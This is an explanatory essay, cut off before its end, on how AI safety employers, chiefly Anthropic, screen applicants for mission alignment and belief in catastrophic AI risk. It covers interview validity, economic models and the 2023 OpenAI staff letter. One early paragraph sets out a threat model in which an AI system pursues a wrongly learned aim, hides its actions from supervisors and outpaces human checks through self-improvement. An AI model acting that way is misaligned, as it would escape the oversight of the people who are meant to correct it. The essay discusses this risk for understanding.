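# Screening AI safety hires for mission alignment and belief in AI risk

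## What employers mean by mission alignment

Some AI companies, nonprofits and research groups that work on AI safety try to find out whether applicants share the organization's purpose, and sometimes whether they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Mission screening is any hiring step that judges whether an applicant shares the employer's purpose, as distinct from their ability to do the work. It may be a question on the application form, a chat with a recruiter, or a separate interview with its own score.

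Suppose an engineer does well in the technical interviews at a company that screens for mission alignment. She then spends an hour discussing her values with an employee from another team. The company turns her down after she says that she finds most talk of AI catastrophe overblown and that the pay attracted her. Recruiters at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warn candidates that they can pass the technical rounds and still fail on culture fit, according to the *Anthropic Culture Guide*, a page from the interview-preparation firm Exponent. According to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly that talent alone is not enough and that the company has rejected very talented people for other reasons.

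The company in this example turned down an engineer who may be better than whoever it hires instead, and it will probably never learn what the engineer would have done. It hopes to avoid hiring someone who would rush a product past a safety test, or leave as soon as a rival offered more money. Whether it decided well depends on how reliably it can identify such people in an hour's conversation, and on how the harm of hiring one compares with the loss of rejecting a good engineer.

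### AI safety work, and why some expect catastrophe

AI safety work tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Much of it is technical. Researchers train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and build monitors to catch misbehavior. Other jobs are more like arms control. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic recruited analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some of the work is philosophical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he joined Anthropic partly for the chance to help design Claude's character.

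None of this requires believing in catastrophe. An engineer can build a monitor for AI systems because the failures are damaging and the problems are interesting, just as other engineers build fraud detection for banks. But many people came to the field because they expect something much worse than ordinary product failures. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale.

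*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism, AI systems that operate beyond human control, and economic disruption among the dangers Amodei has warned about. Even painful economic disruption would usually fall short of the definition. Bioterrorism could meet it if a model gave a small group the expertise to make a weapon that once required a state laboratory.

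The worry about control starts with how AI models are trained. Developers reward outputs that score well rather than writing a model's aims line by line, so a model can learn to pursue something that merely went along with high scores during training. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that was more capable than its supervisors, ran in many copies and could hide what it was doing might pursue the wrong aim in ways that nobody could reverse. The danger grows if AI systems take over AI research, because their abilities could then improve faster than people can check them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, had this danger in mind when he resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving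 superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Skeptics doubt one or more steps in the argument: that AI will become so capable, that its aims will go wrong in a way that testing misses, or that people would be unable to switch it off.

People who accept the argument still disagree about what to do. According to Fore, Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable and that companies can build the technology safely, but he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Coxon quit, and Carlsmith joined Anthropic while unsure it was the best place for him. So an applicant's estimate of the risk doesn't reliably show whether they support the employer, and the most alarmed applicant may think the company should not exist.

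### Motive, belief and habits of reasoning

Employers can mean any of three things by mission alignment. The first is motive, the willingness to give up money or status for the mission. The second is belief, the view that catastrophic AI risk is real and large. The third is epistemic disposition, a lasting habit of reasoning, such as seeking counterevidence or stating confidence accurately, whatever conclusion it leads to. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

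To test for motive, an interviewer might ask, *How would you feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock went to zero?* One applicant to Anthropic recalled a very similar question, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price, according to Fore. A programmer might once have left a bank to work for a hospital at half the pay, and might be willing to do the same again for any employer whose purpose she admired. She could truthfully say that she would accept the loss. But she has nothing else on the list if she considers human extinction far-fetched and chooses her causes out of loyalty to friends, without ever looking hard at the arguments.

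A belief requirement is a hiring condition, stated or unstated, that the applicant thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An employer with this requirement might ask, "How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe in the next thirty years, and why do you think so?" Suppose a researcher sincerely answers "one in three." He would meet the requirement even if he picked up the number from colleagues, has never looked for evidence against it, and wants the job because it pays best and impresses people.

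It might turn away the next candidate, a statistician. She is asked about epistemic disposition: *Tell me about something important you were wrong about. What changed your mind?* She records her predictions, checks how they turned out, and can argue against her own opinions better than most of her opponents can. After some months of reading, she has concluded that the chance of an AI catastrophe is well below one percent. She wants an interesting problem and a market salary. Applicants have noticed that employers may care about this quality. One engineer who went through Anthropic's interviews advised others on Exponent's site to prepare real stories about times they were wrong, and to show some skepticism instead of generic praise for the mission.

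Interview questions seldom separate the different meanings of mission alignment. In Exponent's *Infrastructure Software Engineer Interview Experience*, an engineer whom Anthropic rejected listed "Do you really believe in the mission?" among the interview questions. A "yes" could mean that the applicant approves of the company's aims, thinks the danger from AI is real, or would make sacrifices to reduce it. The engineer felt weakest in a coding round, so the values interview may not have contributed to the rejection.

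The ambiguity can leave rejected applicants guessing why they were turned down. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* retold an anonymous developer's story of an Anthropic interview that moved from past projects to open-source software. The developer said that improvements in tooling should benefit developers everywhere, not just one company. By the developer's account, the recruiter reacted strongly, and the rejection came with advice to "reflect". The developer thought the conversation had become a test of viewpoints. That may be right, but the recruiter may have been listening for a willingness to put safety first or for how the developer handled disagreement, or the company may have had some other reason. Anthropic had not responded to the story.

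Employers often emphasize motive when they describe mission alignment. When Anthropic asked applicants not to use AI to answer certain questions, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to assess people's "genuine interest and motivations". That wording could include an applicant who cares about making AI safe but doubts that it will end in disaster.

Skill is also harder to separate from epistemic disposition than from belief. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that as AI agents spread through the company, its hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. People who direct groups of AI agents have to notice errors in the agents' output and in their own plans. An employer could have good reason to test for that ability even if it had no interest in candidates' opinions about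 extinction.

### How to tell whether a screen works

Psychologists who study hiring have a few terms for how well a screen works, and these terms apply to a conversation about values as much as to a coding test.

The selection ratio is the share of applicants who are hired or who pass a given stage. An organization that hires 20 people from 1,000 applicants has a selection ratio of 0.02. If the ratio is close to 1, the screen hardly matters, since nearly everyone passes. A low ratio gives the screen more influence, but it can also make an employer careless about the screen's errors, because there always seems to be another good candidate. The employer can't count on that when the job needs a rare specialty that, say, only four applicants have.

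A screen can produce false positives, who pass but lack the quality sought, and false negatives, who have the quality but are rejected. With a given interview, a stricter passing mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and only a more accurate interview reduces both. Employers are also much more likely to notice false positives, because those applicants join the staff and may eventually cause trouble, while false negatives work elsewhere.

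The validity coefficient measures accuracy as the correlation, from -1 to 1, between a hiring measure and a later outcome such as job performance. Zero means the measure is useless for predicting the outcome, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. For example, an employer could give 200 applicants a values interview, hire all of them regardless of the result, and check two years later which of them were good hires.

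| | Good hire | Poor hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the interview | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Failed the interview | 30 | 70 | 100 |

With two possible results and two possible outcomes, the correlation is (70 × 70 − 30 × 30) divided by the square root of the product of the two row totals and two column totals. Each total is 100, so the correlation is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.40. At 0.20 the top row would split 60 to 40, and at zero it would split 50 to 50. If the employer had hired only those who passed, it would have had 30 false positives on its staff and 30 false negatives working elsewhere. Like most employers, it would also have had no bottom row, so it could not have calculated the correlation.

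To know whether its screen is worth having, an employer also needs some idea of who applies. Suppose that 180 of the 200 applicants would be good hires, perhaps because people who dislike the mission do not apply. The interviewer, as perceptive as before, still passes 70 percent of the good applicants and 30 percent of the poor ones. Of the 68 people who fail, 54 would have been good hires, and the validity coefficient falls to about 0.25. If instead only 20 of the 200 would be good hires, 68 people pass, and 54 of them would be poor hires.

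An interview's accuracy also depends on how the interviewer runs it. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer follows the conversation wherever it goes and forms an overall impression. Many interviews fall in between. In Anthropic's culture interview, for example, the questions are suggestions rather than a full script, a former employee told Mills.

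### Three positions

Those who would require commitment to the mission argue that safety work involves many choices no manager can supervise, so the people making them must care enough about its purpose to make sacrifices for it. Those who would hire on skill alone answer that good work reduces the danger no matter who does it, and that a capable skeptic is more useful than a mediocre believer. Those who would select for good reasoning want colleagues who follow the evidence in either direction, even if it leads them to conclude that their employer is wrong.

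These positions differ partly over values, but much of the dispute is about facts. Requiring commitment makes most sense if people who share their employer's values do better work or stay longer, and if interviewers can tell conviction from rehearsed agreement. If they can't, the requirement will favor people who have learned what to say. Hiring on skill alone makes more sense the more able applicants a belief requirement drives away, but less if indifferent employees cut corners. Advocates of hiring for good reasoning worry that an organization of believers will think alike and miss its own mistakes. They need evidence that this happens and a way to recognize good reasoning in a stranger. Paid work tests and trial periods might help all three camps, because they let an employer watch people work before committing to them. Employers would still need to find out how much better these methods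 work than an interview, and whether they reveal anything about motive or belief.

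## How AI labs, nonprofits and government institutes screen applicants

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, a separate conversation about values, motives and conduct. Executives, reporters, applicants and interview coaches have all described it, but most of them have reasons to be biased. Anthropic's executives want to attract recruits and customers, and coaching firms earn more if candidates think the interview is hard. Applicants usually go through it once, and some write about it soon after a rejection. The accounts agree on most of the process but conflict over how long Anthropic has asked its best-known question and how much a bad result counts against a candidate.

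### What Anthropic tells applicants

Anthropic lists seven principles on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. One is to put the mission first, and the company calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Another is that AI could bring unprecedented risks if things go badly and unprecedented benefits if they go well. This principle doesn't specify how likely either outcome is, so a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could accept it.

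In its hiring advice, Anthropic says it wants "clarity, judgment, and a genuine interest in the mission" from applicants for policy, operations and business jobs, and that its interviewers ask what draws people to the work. It tells engineers and researchers to expect questions about their experience and motivation, and says about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined. The company's 2025 careers page, *Join the team*, had much the same advice. Neither version includes the term "culture interview" or a warning that a candidate can do well on the coding and fail on values.

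Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has been more open about it. She had led recruiting at OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and she set up the culture interview when Anthropic began, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024). She argued for it because interviewers will judge culture anyway, and if nobody has written down which qualities matter, they go by "vibes" and favor people who resemble themselves. She advised companies to name the qualities, decide how to assess each one, and be as objective as possible.

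In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), Amodei said the interview looks for mission alignment, integrity and collaboration, among other things she preferred not to give away. By mission alignment she meant that people come because they care about the company's public-benefit mission, and by integrity that they have made hard decisions to stand up for their values, "whatever those are".

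That last phrase broadens the integrity test. A pacifist who gave up a promotion to avoid weapons work could pass it, and so could an army officer who reported a superior for fraud. Only the mission alignment question requires any agreement with Anthropic, and as Amodei described it, that agreement is about motive. She didn't say that a candidate must think catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic lets candidates use Claude to prepare for its hiring process. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), the company asks applicants to write their own first drafts and then lets them use Claude to polish the result. It encourages them to practice interview answers with Claude and to have it write a study guide that covers AI safety concepts. It forbids AI help in live interviews unless the interviewer allows it. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe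 interviews, but people make the hiring decisions.

### Before the culture interview

Anthropic asks candidates about the mission before any interview. Its application form has a written question about why they want to work there, according to Design Gurus' *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?*, a guide from an interview-preparation company. On the form, Anthropic tells applicants that it values this answer highly and that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long.

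For software engineers, the next step is a 30-minute call with a recruiter. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, from interviewing.io, describes the sequence based on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. Candidates then take a coding challenge of 60 to 90 minutes, which the company may skip for employee referrals. The final round takes four or five hours and usually consists of a talk with the hiring manager, two coding sessions, a system design session and an hour on values. The whole process lasts three to four weeks.

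According to interviewing.io, some strong engineers fail Anthropic's recruiter call because they can explain why they want to work on AI but not why they chose Anthropic. Interviewing.io advises candidates to know how Anthropic differs from OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left because they thought safety deserved as much weight as building larger models. Its reading list has two long essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the company's statement of its views on safety.

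At this stage, the screen mostly tests preparation. The call would be easy for someone who has followed the debate about AI risk for years, but also for someone who spent a weekend with the reading list. It can still be useful if it removes people who send the same application to every AI developer. But it will also remove some good engineers who never thought to read a chief executive's essays and would have come to care about the mission after joining.

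Repeated screening adds to such losses. Suppose the form, the recruiter's call and the culture interview each pass 80 percent of the applicants who share the company's purpose. If the errors are independent, only about 51 percent of those applicants pass all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The loss is smaller if the errors overlap, as they would if the same shy people did badly each time. With complete overlap, 80 percent would pass.

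Anthropic was less formal when it was small. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining in late 2022, when about forty people worked there. He had done well in the interviews but was leaning toward a contract at OpenAI. After lunch at the office, one of the founders took him aside for a casual, wide-ranging talk about how to make AI go well, and Vendrov thinks he decided to join during it. In his telling, the founder was persuading him at least as much as testing him. Vendrov was writing four years later and warns that he gives only the gist of what people said.

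### Inside the culture interview

Anthropic gives the culture interview to candidates for every kind of job. Mills reported that an employee nominated for the task conducts it. According to *Talent culture strategy at Anthropic*, an article by the recruiting software vendor MokaHR, interviewers must have worked at the company for at least 30 days and completed several stages of training in its culture and values. MokaHR attributes this rule to Nick Lewis, who leads recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing teams.

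Thirty days is a short time, and the staff more than doubled in 2026. Daniela Amodei put it at 2,500 in January, and Fore put it at 5,300 when the company listed its shares in November. More than half of the people who might conduct a culture interview had therefore joined that year. Whether they all apply the same standard depends heavily on their training, especially because they choose from suggested questions instead of following a script.

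Much of the interview is about the candidate's past. Mills found that interviewers ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced and how they handled it. According to interviewing.io, they also ask about times the candidate pushed back against something or gave up a strong belief. Interviewers also pose hypothetical cases with no clean answer. Follow-up questions focus on how the candidate felt at the time and feels now, and several candidates told interviewing.io that the hour was more like therapy than a job interview.

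Suppose a candidate says she once discovered that her employer was overstating the accuracy of a medical device. A technical interviewer might ask how she found the error. A culture interviewer might ask why she waited two weeks to tell anyone, what she was afraid of, and whether she is still ashamed of the delay. A Bloomberg reporter who had talked to candidates and recruiters said on television that people used to describing work projects don't expect so much introspection. Some candidates pay for coaching.

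The same reporter said that at many companies a culture interview only checks that the candidate isn't odd, whereas Anthropic wants people who think differently and push back. But she added that Anthropic has a very definite sense of its own culture and looks for people who fit it. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews to see how candidates actually think* also reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company.

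It is unclear how much disagreement Anthropic welcomes. According to interviewing.io's guide for candidates, interviewers care whether people hold to their values under pressure, not whether they have the right opinions about AI, and thoughtful disagreement is received better than agreement. But the guide also describes the round as a way to find people who have internalized Anthropic's worldview, not just memorized it. This suggests that a candidate with firm values but a completely different worldview would fail, although the earlier advice suggests she would pass.

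One way to reconcile them is that interviewers welcome disagreement within limits. A candidate could probably argue that Anthropic releases models too quickly, or that Amodei is too optimistic about curing diseases, because both criticisms take the company's concerns seriously. Arguing that the whole subject of AI catastrophe is a distraction would test the interviewer's openness more.

In Glassdoor's *Anthropic Interview Questions*, a collection of candidate reports, one applicant recalls that interviewers seemed to care deeply whether people understood the mission and could reason seriously about the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The applicant advised others to bring a clear point of view on AI safety. This account suggests a standard somewhere between requiring belief and testing reasoning. Someone with no opinion would struggle to meet it, but a well-informed skeptic could if the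 interviewer cared about the quality of the argument.

Belief in catastrophe was evidently not the only reason people worked at Anthropic in its early days. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. The teammate may well have thought the danger was real too, but either he was hired without that worry being his main motive, or his main motive changed afterward.

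Other evidence makes the interview look more like an initiation. The Washington Post reported in *Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future* (2026) that an Anthropic hiring manager had texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot the newspaper reviewed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces this part of the article. The newspaper also reported that even back-office and policy recruits faced the culture interview, citing former employees and a 2022 copy of the careers page.

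The manager who wrote the text apparently thought that a candidate should expect questions about their readiness to join a group with strong shared convictions, as well as about honesty and teamwork. The text is useful evidence because the manager took part in hiring and was writing privately. But it was one person's joke, and people joke about cults at many companies with strong cultures.

People familiar with the company also told the Post that staff consider it obvious that AI will surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. In a 2022 memo, Dario Amodei estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. This doesn't prove that interviewers select for these views, since staff who arrived with other opinions could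 have changed them later. According to Slashdot's extracts, Amodei addresses the staff in essays, long memos and talks twice a month.

### The question about worthless stock

Candidates remember Anthropic's best-known question differently. The applicant who spoke to Mills remembered being asked how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. Others recalled a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. *Mission as Management*, an essay by the management consultant Meyer, gives a version that it attributes to a Time magazine profile. It asks whether the candidate would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic decided not to release models because it could not guarantee their safety.

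These versions test somewhat different things. A parent with a mortgage could feel terrible about losing the money and still support the decision. An interviewer who asked how she felt, but scored her answer as a measure of her willingness, would reject her for being honest.

Something like this may have happened to a candidate whose post on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, is quoted by Mills. The candidate told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock became worthless, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", the candidate wrote. The interviewer may have disliked it for another reason, such as that the candidate didn't say what they would do if the two aims conflicted.

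People also disagree about when Anthropic started asking the question. Two former employees told Mills that it had not previously been part of the process, and Fore, citing Mills's August 2026 report, wrote that the company "had begun" to ask it. But posts on Blind indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Meyer also discussed the version from Time during Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, apparently some months before August. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", but the interview could be that old even if this question is recent.

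The accounts may all be accurate. If interviewers choose from suggested questions, some could have used this one in 2025 while others had never seen it. The former employees may also have left before it appeared, or may have known only the interviews they took part in. The question most likely spread gradually, at some point after the company's early years.

When Anthropic started asking the question is a clue to its purpose. In 2022, Anthropic had forty employees and its stock was a gamble, so someone who mainly wanted to get rich had many safer choices. By 2026, a job offer there could make a person wealthy within months. If Anthropic adopted the question as its shares became more valuable, it was probably responding to a new kind of applicant. Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If the question is older, that would suggest a more general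 interest in applicants' willingness to make sacrifices.

### Whether a bad result is a veto

Failing Anthropic's culture interview "pretty much kills your chances", according to The Decoder. The formal rule seems less strict. Interviewers try to reach a consensus on each candidate, according to interviewing.io, and the hiring manager decides when they can't.

Under that rule, a culture interviewer who firmly objects can prevent a consensus, but the hiring manager can still hire the candidate. To do so, the manager would have to overrule a colleague on whether the candidate shares the company's purpose, at a company that calls its purpose the final arbiter of decisions. Few managers would do that for an ordinary candidate, though they might for a rare specialist whom the interviewer found merely unconvincing. A bad result is therefore probably close to a veto in most cases.

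interviewing.io also reports, on the word of Anthropic's recruiters, that the values round is where most candidates fail. This doesn't mean that most candidates fail the values round. Suppose 100 people reach the final round, 20 of them get offers, and 45 of the other 80 fall short on values. Most of the failures would then be failures on values, but 55 of the 100 would have passed that interview, for a selection ratio of 0.55 at that stage. The coding challenge might have eliminated hundreds of people before then. The firm also sells coaching by Anthropic engineers, so it has a reason to stress a round that candidates find hard to prepare for.

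After the interviews, Anthropic checks references. It asks how the candidate handled conflict and ethical problems at work, according to interviewing.io. This could correct some errors in the culture interview, because a former manager may remember an incident differently from the candidate. It could also introduce new errors, because a manager who ignored a safety problem might give a worse reference to a candidate who complained about it than to one who kept quiet.

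Good references don't guarantee an offer either. In Glassdoor's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Questions*, one applicant describes passing the final round, supplying references and then hearing nothing for two weeks. The hiring manager then told the applicant that the company would not go ahead, but the recruiting team said that the references had been very positive and that the application was still marked as open. The applicant never learned why the company had rejected them.

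### Pay, pledges and second chances

A source told Mills that Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, so candidates can only accept or decline the standard offer. This policy keeps skilled negotiators from earning more than colleagues who do the same work. It also means recruiters can't learn much about candidates' motives from how hard they bargain. Even so, interviewing.io advises candidates not to share their salary expectations during the recruiter's call, as with any employer.

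Anthropic's salaries reach $850,000 before stock, according to The Decoder. The company asks applicants whether they would give up a fortune, but its high pay makes it harder to infer their motives from their decision to accept the job. A nonprofit that paid a third as much would learn more about a programmer's motives from her acceptance.

In 2022 an Anthropic recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his stock to charity, and mentioned that all the founders had done so. Vendrov said yes, though it was unclear to him whether the job offer depended on his answer. Such a pledge could reveal more than an answer about an imaginary crash, because a person who keeps it gives up real money. But a candidate who suspects that the job depends on it has a strong reason to agree whatever he thinks of charity. Anthropic now matches employees' donations one for one, up to 25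 percent of their stock grant, and its careers page calls the program optional.

Rejected candidates can apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed. This policy makes sense for an engineer who failed a coding round, because she can practice and take a harder job before reapplying. But because the company gives no feedback on interviews, someone who failed the culture interview may not know it, and the exception doesn't mention changes in beliefs. The 12-month rule was already on the 2025 page, but the applicant who got good references recalled on Glassdoor that a recruiter had said six months. Recruiters may have some discretion, or this one may have made a mistake.

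### How other employers differ

According to the software vendor MokaHR, OpenAI screens hard for technical ability and for how quickly a candidate's career is progressing, but does not make offers depend on values as explicitly as Anthropic does. This is not OpenAI's own account of its hiring. Even if it is right, an OpenAI manager could still ask about the mission in an ordinary interview and count the answer, but there would be no separate values round that a candidate could fail.

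Some organizations screen applicants through their public positions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and it campaigns for an international halt to its development. People who find this absurd are unlikely to apply, whatever the job advertisement says. Some of the institute's jobs are also hard to do well without believing the argument. A writer who thought it was wrong could draft an essay in favor of it, but would probably do it badly and would have to mislead readers about her own views.

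METR, another nonprofit, measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. A skeptic could do that work in good conscience, because the measurements are useful both to people who expect AI to become dangerous and to those who want to show that it hasn't. Such an employer has less need to require belief in AI risk, though it might still do so for other reasons, such as trust among colleagues.

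Government employers have less freedom to choose whom they hire. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is part of a government department. With some exceptions, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to select people on merit, through fair and open competition. A hiring panel can ask why someone wants the job and test whether they understand the risks the institute studies. But it would struggle to justify rejecting a well-qualified applicant for thinking catastrophe unlikely, unless it could show that the opinion would harm the work.

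Civil servants must also serve governments of any party, however seriously those governments take AI risk. Security vetting is a separate check on whether a person can be trusted with sensitive information, so an applicant could pass the hiring panel and still fail the vetting.

| Employer | What it asks or judges | Stage | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Why the applicant wants to work there | Application form | Preparation company (Design Gurus) |
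| Anthropic | Why this company and not another AI developer | Recruiter's call | Coaching firm (interviewing.io) |
| Anthropic | Mission alignment, integrity, collaboration | Culture interview | Company president (Sixth Street) |
| Anthropic | A moral quandary; the reaction to worthless stock | Culture interview | Reporter's interviews (Mills) |
| Anthropic | Conduct in conflicts and ethical problems | References | Coaching firm (interviewing.io) |
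| Anthropic | A pledge to donate stock | Around the offer, in 2022 | Former employee's memoir (Vendrov) |
| OpenAI | Technical ability and career progress, with no explicit values test | Hiring process as a whole | Software vendor (MokaHR) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Merit; trustworthiness with sensitive information | Open competition; separate vetting | Statute for the merit rule |

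## The case for requiring commitment to the mission

Rejecting good engineers over their values deprives a company of talent, so people who favor it need a reason to think that commitment changes what employees do. Their arguments concern work that a manager can't check, what staff do in a crisis, how fast growth affects a company's purpose, and where engineers go when they leave.

### Work that is hard to check

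Suppose an AI company asks a researcher to find out whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. After three weeks of testing, she reports that it couldn't. A careless researcher might hand in nearly the same report, because a test also finds nothing when nobody asks the model the right questions. Her manager could repeat the work, but that would take another three weeks and the launch is on Friday. So the company depends on her to try even the tedious variations that she could skip without anyone knowing.

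Dario Amodei often talks about this kind of trust. On a podcast in February 2026, he said he can speak to employees without a filter because "we try to hire people that we trust" (Fortune, 2026). He also said the company had done well, though not perfectly, at making sure that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). A product team with that faith in the safety team's motives can accept bad news about a launch without suspecting a power grab.

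Economists have a formal version of the argument. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who can see whether a project succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, which lies between 0 and 1. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is more unpleasant than the last. The employer pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. Some workers care about the mission, so they also value success itself by an amount θ. The worker chooses the effort that maximizes e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ.

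Motivation therefore has the same effect as a bonus, but the employer doesn't have to pay for it. If success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, and the worker has only poor offers elsewhere, the most profitable bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is greater than π. If the worker has good offers elsewhere, the employer has to match them. The table shows the results when π is 0.6, the fixed wage is zero, and a good outside offer is worth 0.125 to the worker after subtracting the cost of effort.

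| Worker | Offers elsewhere | Bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (θ = 0) | Poor | 0.30 | 30% |
| Committed (θ = 0.2) | Poor | 0.20 | 40% |
| Indifferent (θ = 0) | Good | 0.50 | 50% |
| Committed (θ = 0.2) | Good | 0.30 | 50% |

An employer can pay committed workers less than uncommitted ones, but gets more effort from them only when outside offers are poor. AI engineers have very good outside offers, so by this reasoning, hiring for commitment would save Anthropic money without improving the work, though its high salaries suggest that it isn't making those savings.

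But the case for commitment is stronger in AI safety than in the model. Besley and Ghatak assume the employer can see success and pay for it, whereas a company may not learn for years whether a safety test was any good. Until then it has no result to base a bonus on, so b is zero and effort equals θ. A committed researcher still tries, while an indifferent one does as little as she can get away with. This is a good argument for requiring commitment from safety researchers, but a weak one for requiring it from an engineer who speeds up servers, because the company can see her results the same day.

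Besley and Ghatak also assume that employers know exactly which mission each worker cares about, and that all workers are equally able. Neither is true of a company that has to infer commitment from an hour's conversation and may have to accept less able candidates to get it. In their model, a worker with the wrong mission is at worst indifferent to the project, whereas a researcher who has come to think that her employer's AI systems endanger everyone may want it to fail.

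Skeptics of mission screening would rather make the work easier to check. Airlines have a second person inspect critical repairs rather than screening mechanics for their fear of crashes. An AI company could have a colleague repeat a sample of each researcher's tests, or give outside testers access to the model. This would also catch honest mistakes, which committed people make too. Advocates of screening can answer that an airline inspector has a manual to check against, while much safety research is too new to have one. That seems right for research on unfamiliar dangers, but less so for tests that a company runs on every new model.

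### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Within three days, hundreds of employees had signed an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back in under a week with a mostly new board.

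The directors formally had the final say, but most of OpenAI's value lay in the knowledge of employees who could start at Microsoft the following week. Advocates of mission screening can conclude from this that a board or a written policy can stop a dangerous project only if enough of the staff will accept the decision. Many OpenAI employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Anthropic now asks candidates whether they would accept such a loss, and employees chosen for that willingness might have waited to hear the board's reasons.

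Opponents can cite the same letter. The signatories wrote that the directors had undermined OpenAI's mission, and they objected that the board had told them destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who helped lead its research on controlling superhuman AI and had voted to remove Altman. It's hard to imagine a values interview rejecting him for lack of commitment. Others may have signed because they liked Altman, feared for their shares, were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself, or saw that nearly everyone around them had signed. Nobody can tell how many of the 700 signed for each reason, so the episode shows how much power the staff had but not whether different hiring would have changed how they used it.

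It also shows how commitment to a mission can become loyalty to a company. Employees rarely encounter the mission separately from the people who explain it. In 2022, Vendrov told an Anthropic founder that the government wouldn't act on AI until far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. That reply decided the matter for Vendrov. He already wanted AI to go well, and his confidence in the founder seems to have persuaded him.

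Amodei strongly influences what Anthropic's staff take the mission to be. He regularly gives them talks that range from product strategy to geopolitics. His output had established a "constellation of beliefs" at the company, according to a Washington Post article extracted on Slashdot. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in The Information. Moneycontrol reported Amodei as saying that two employees who quit came back within two weeks and apologized. People don't usually apologize for changing jobs unless they feel that they have let someone down, though these two may only have been polite.

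If screening selects people who are prone to such loyalty, it could leave a company with nobody to resist its leaders in the very crisis the advocates worry about. Jacob Coxon is some evidence against this, since he resigned from Anthropic in protest after presumably passing its culture interview. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. But a single resignation does little to restrain a company of thousands, and it leaves the decisions to the people who stay.

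### Growth and dilution

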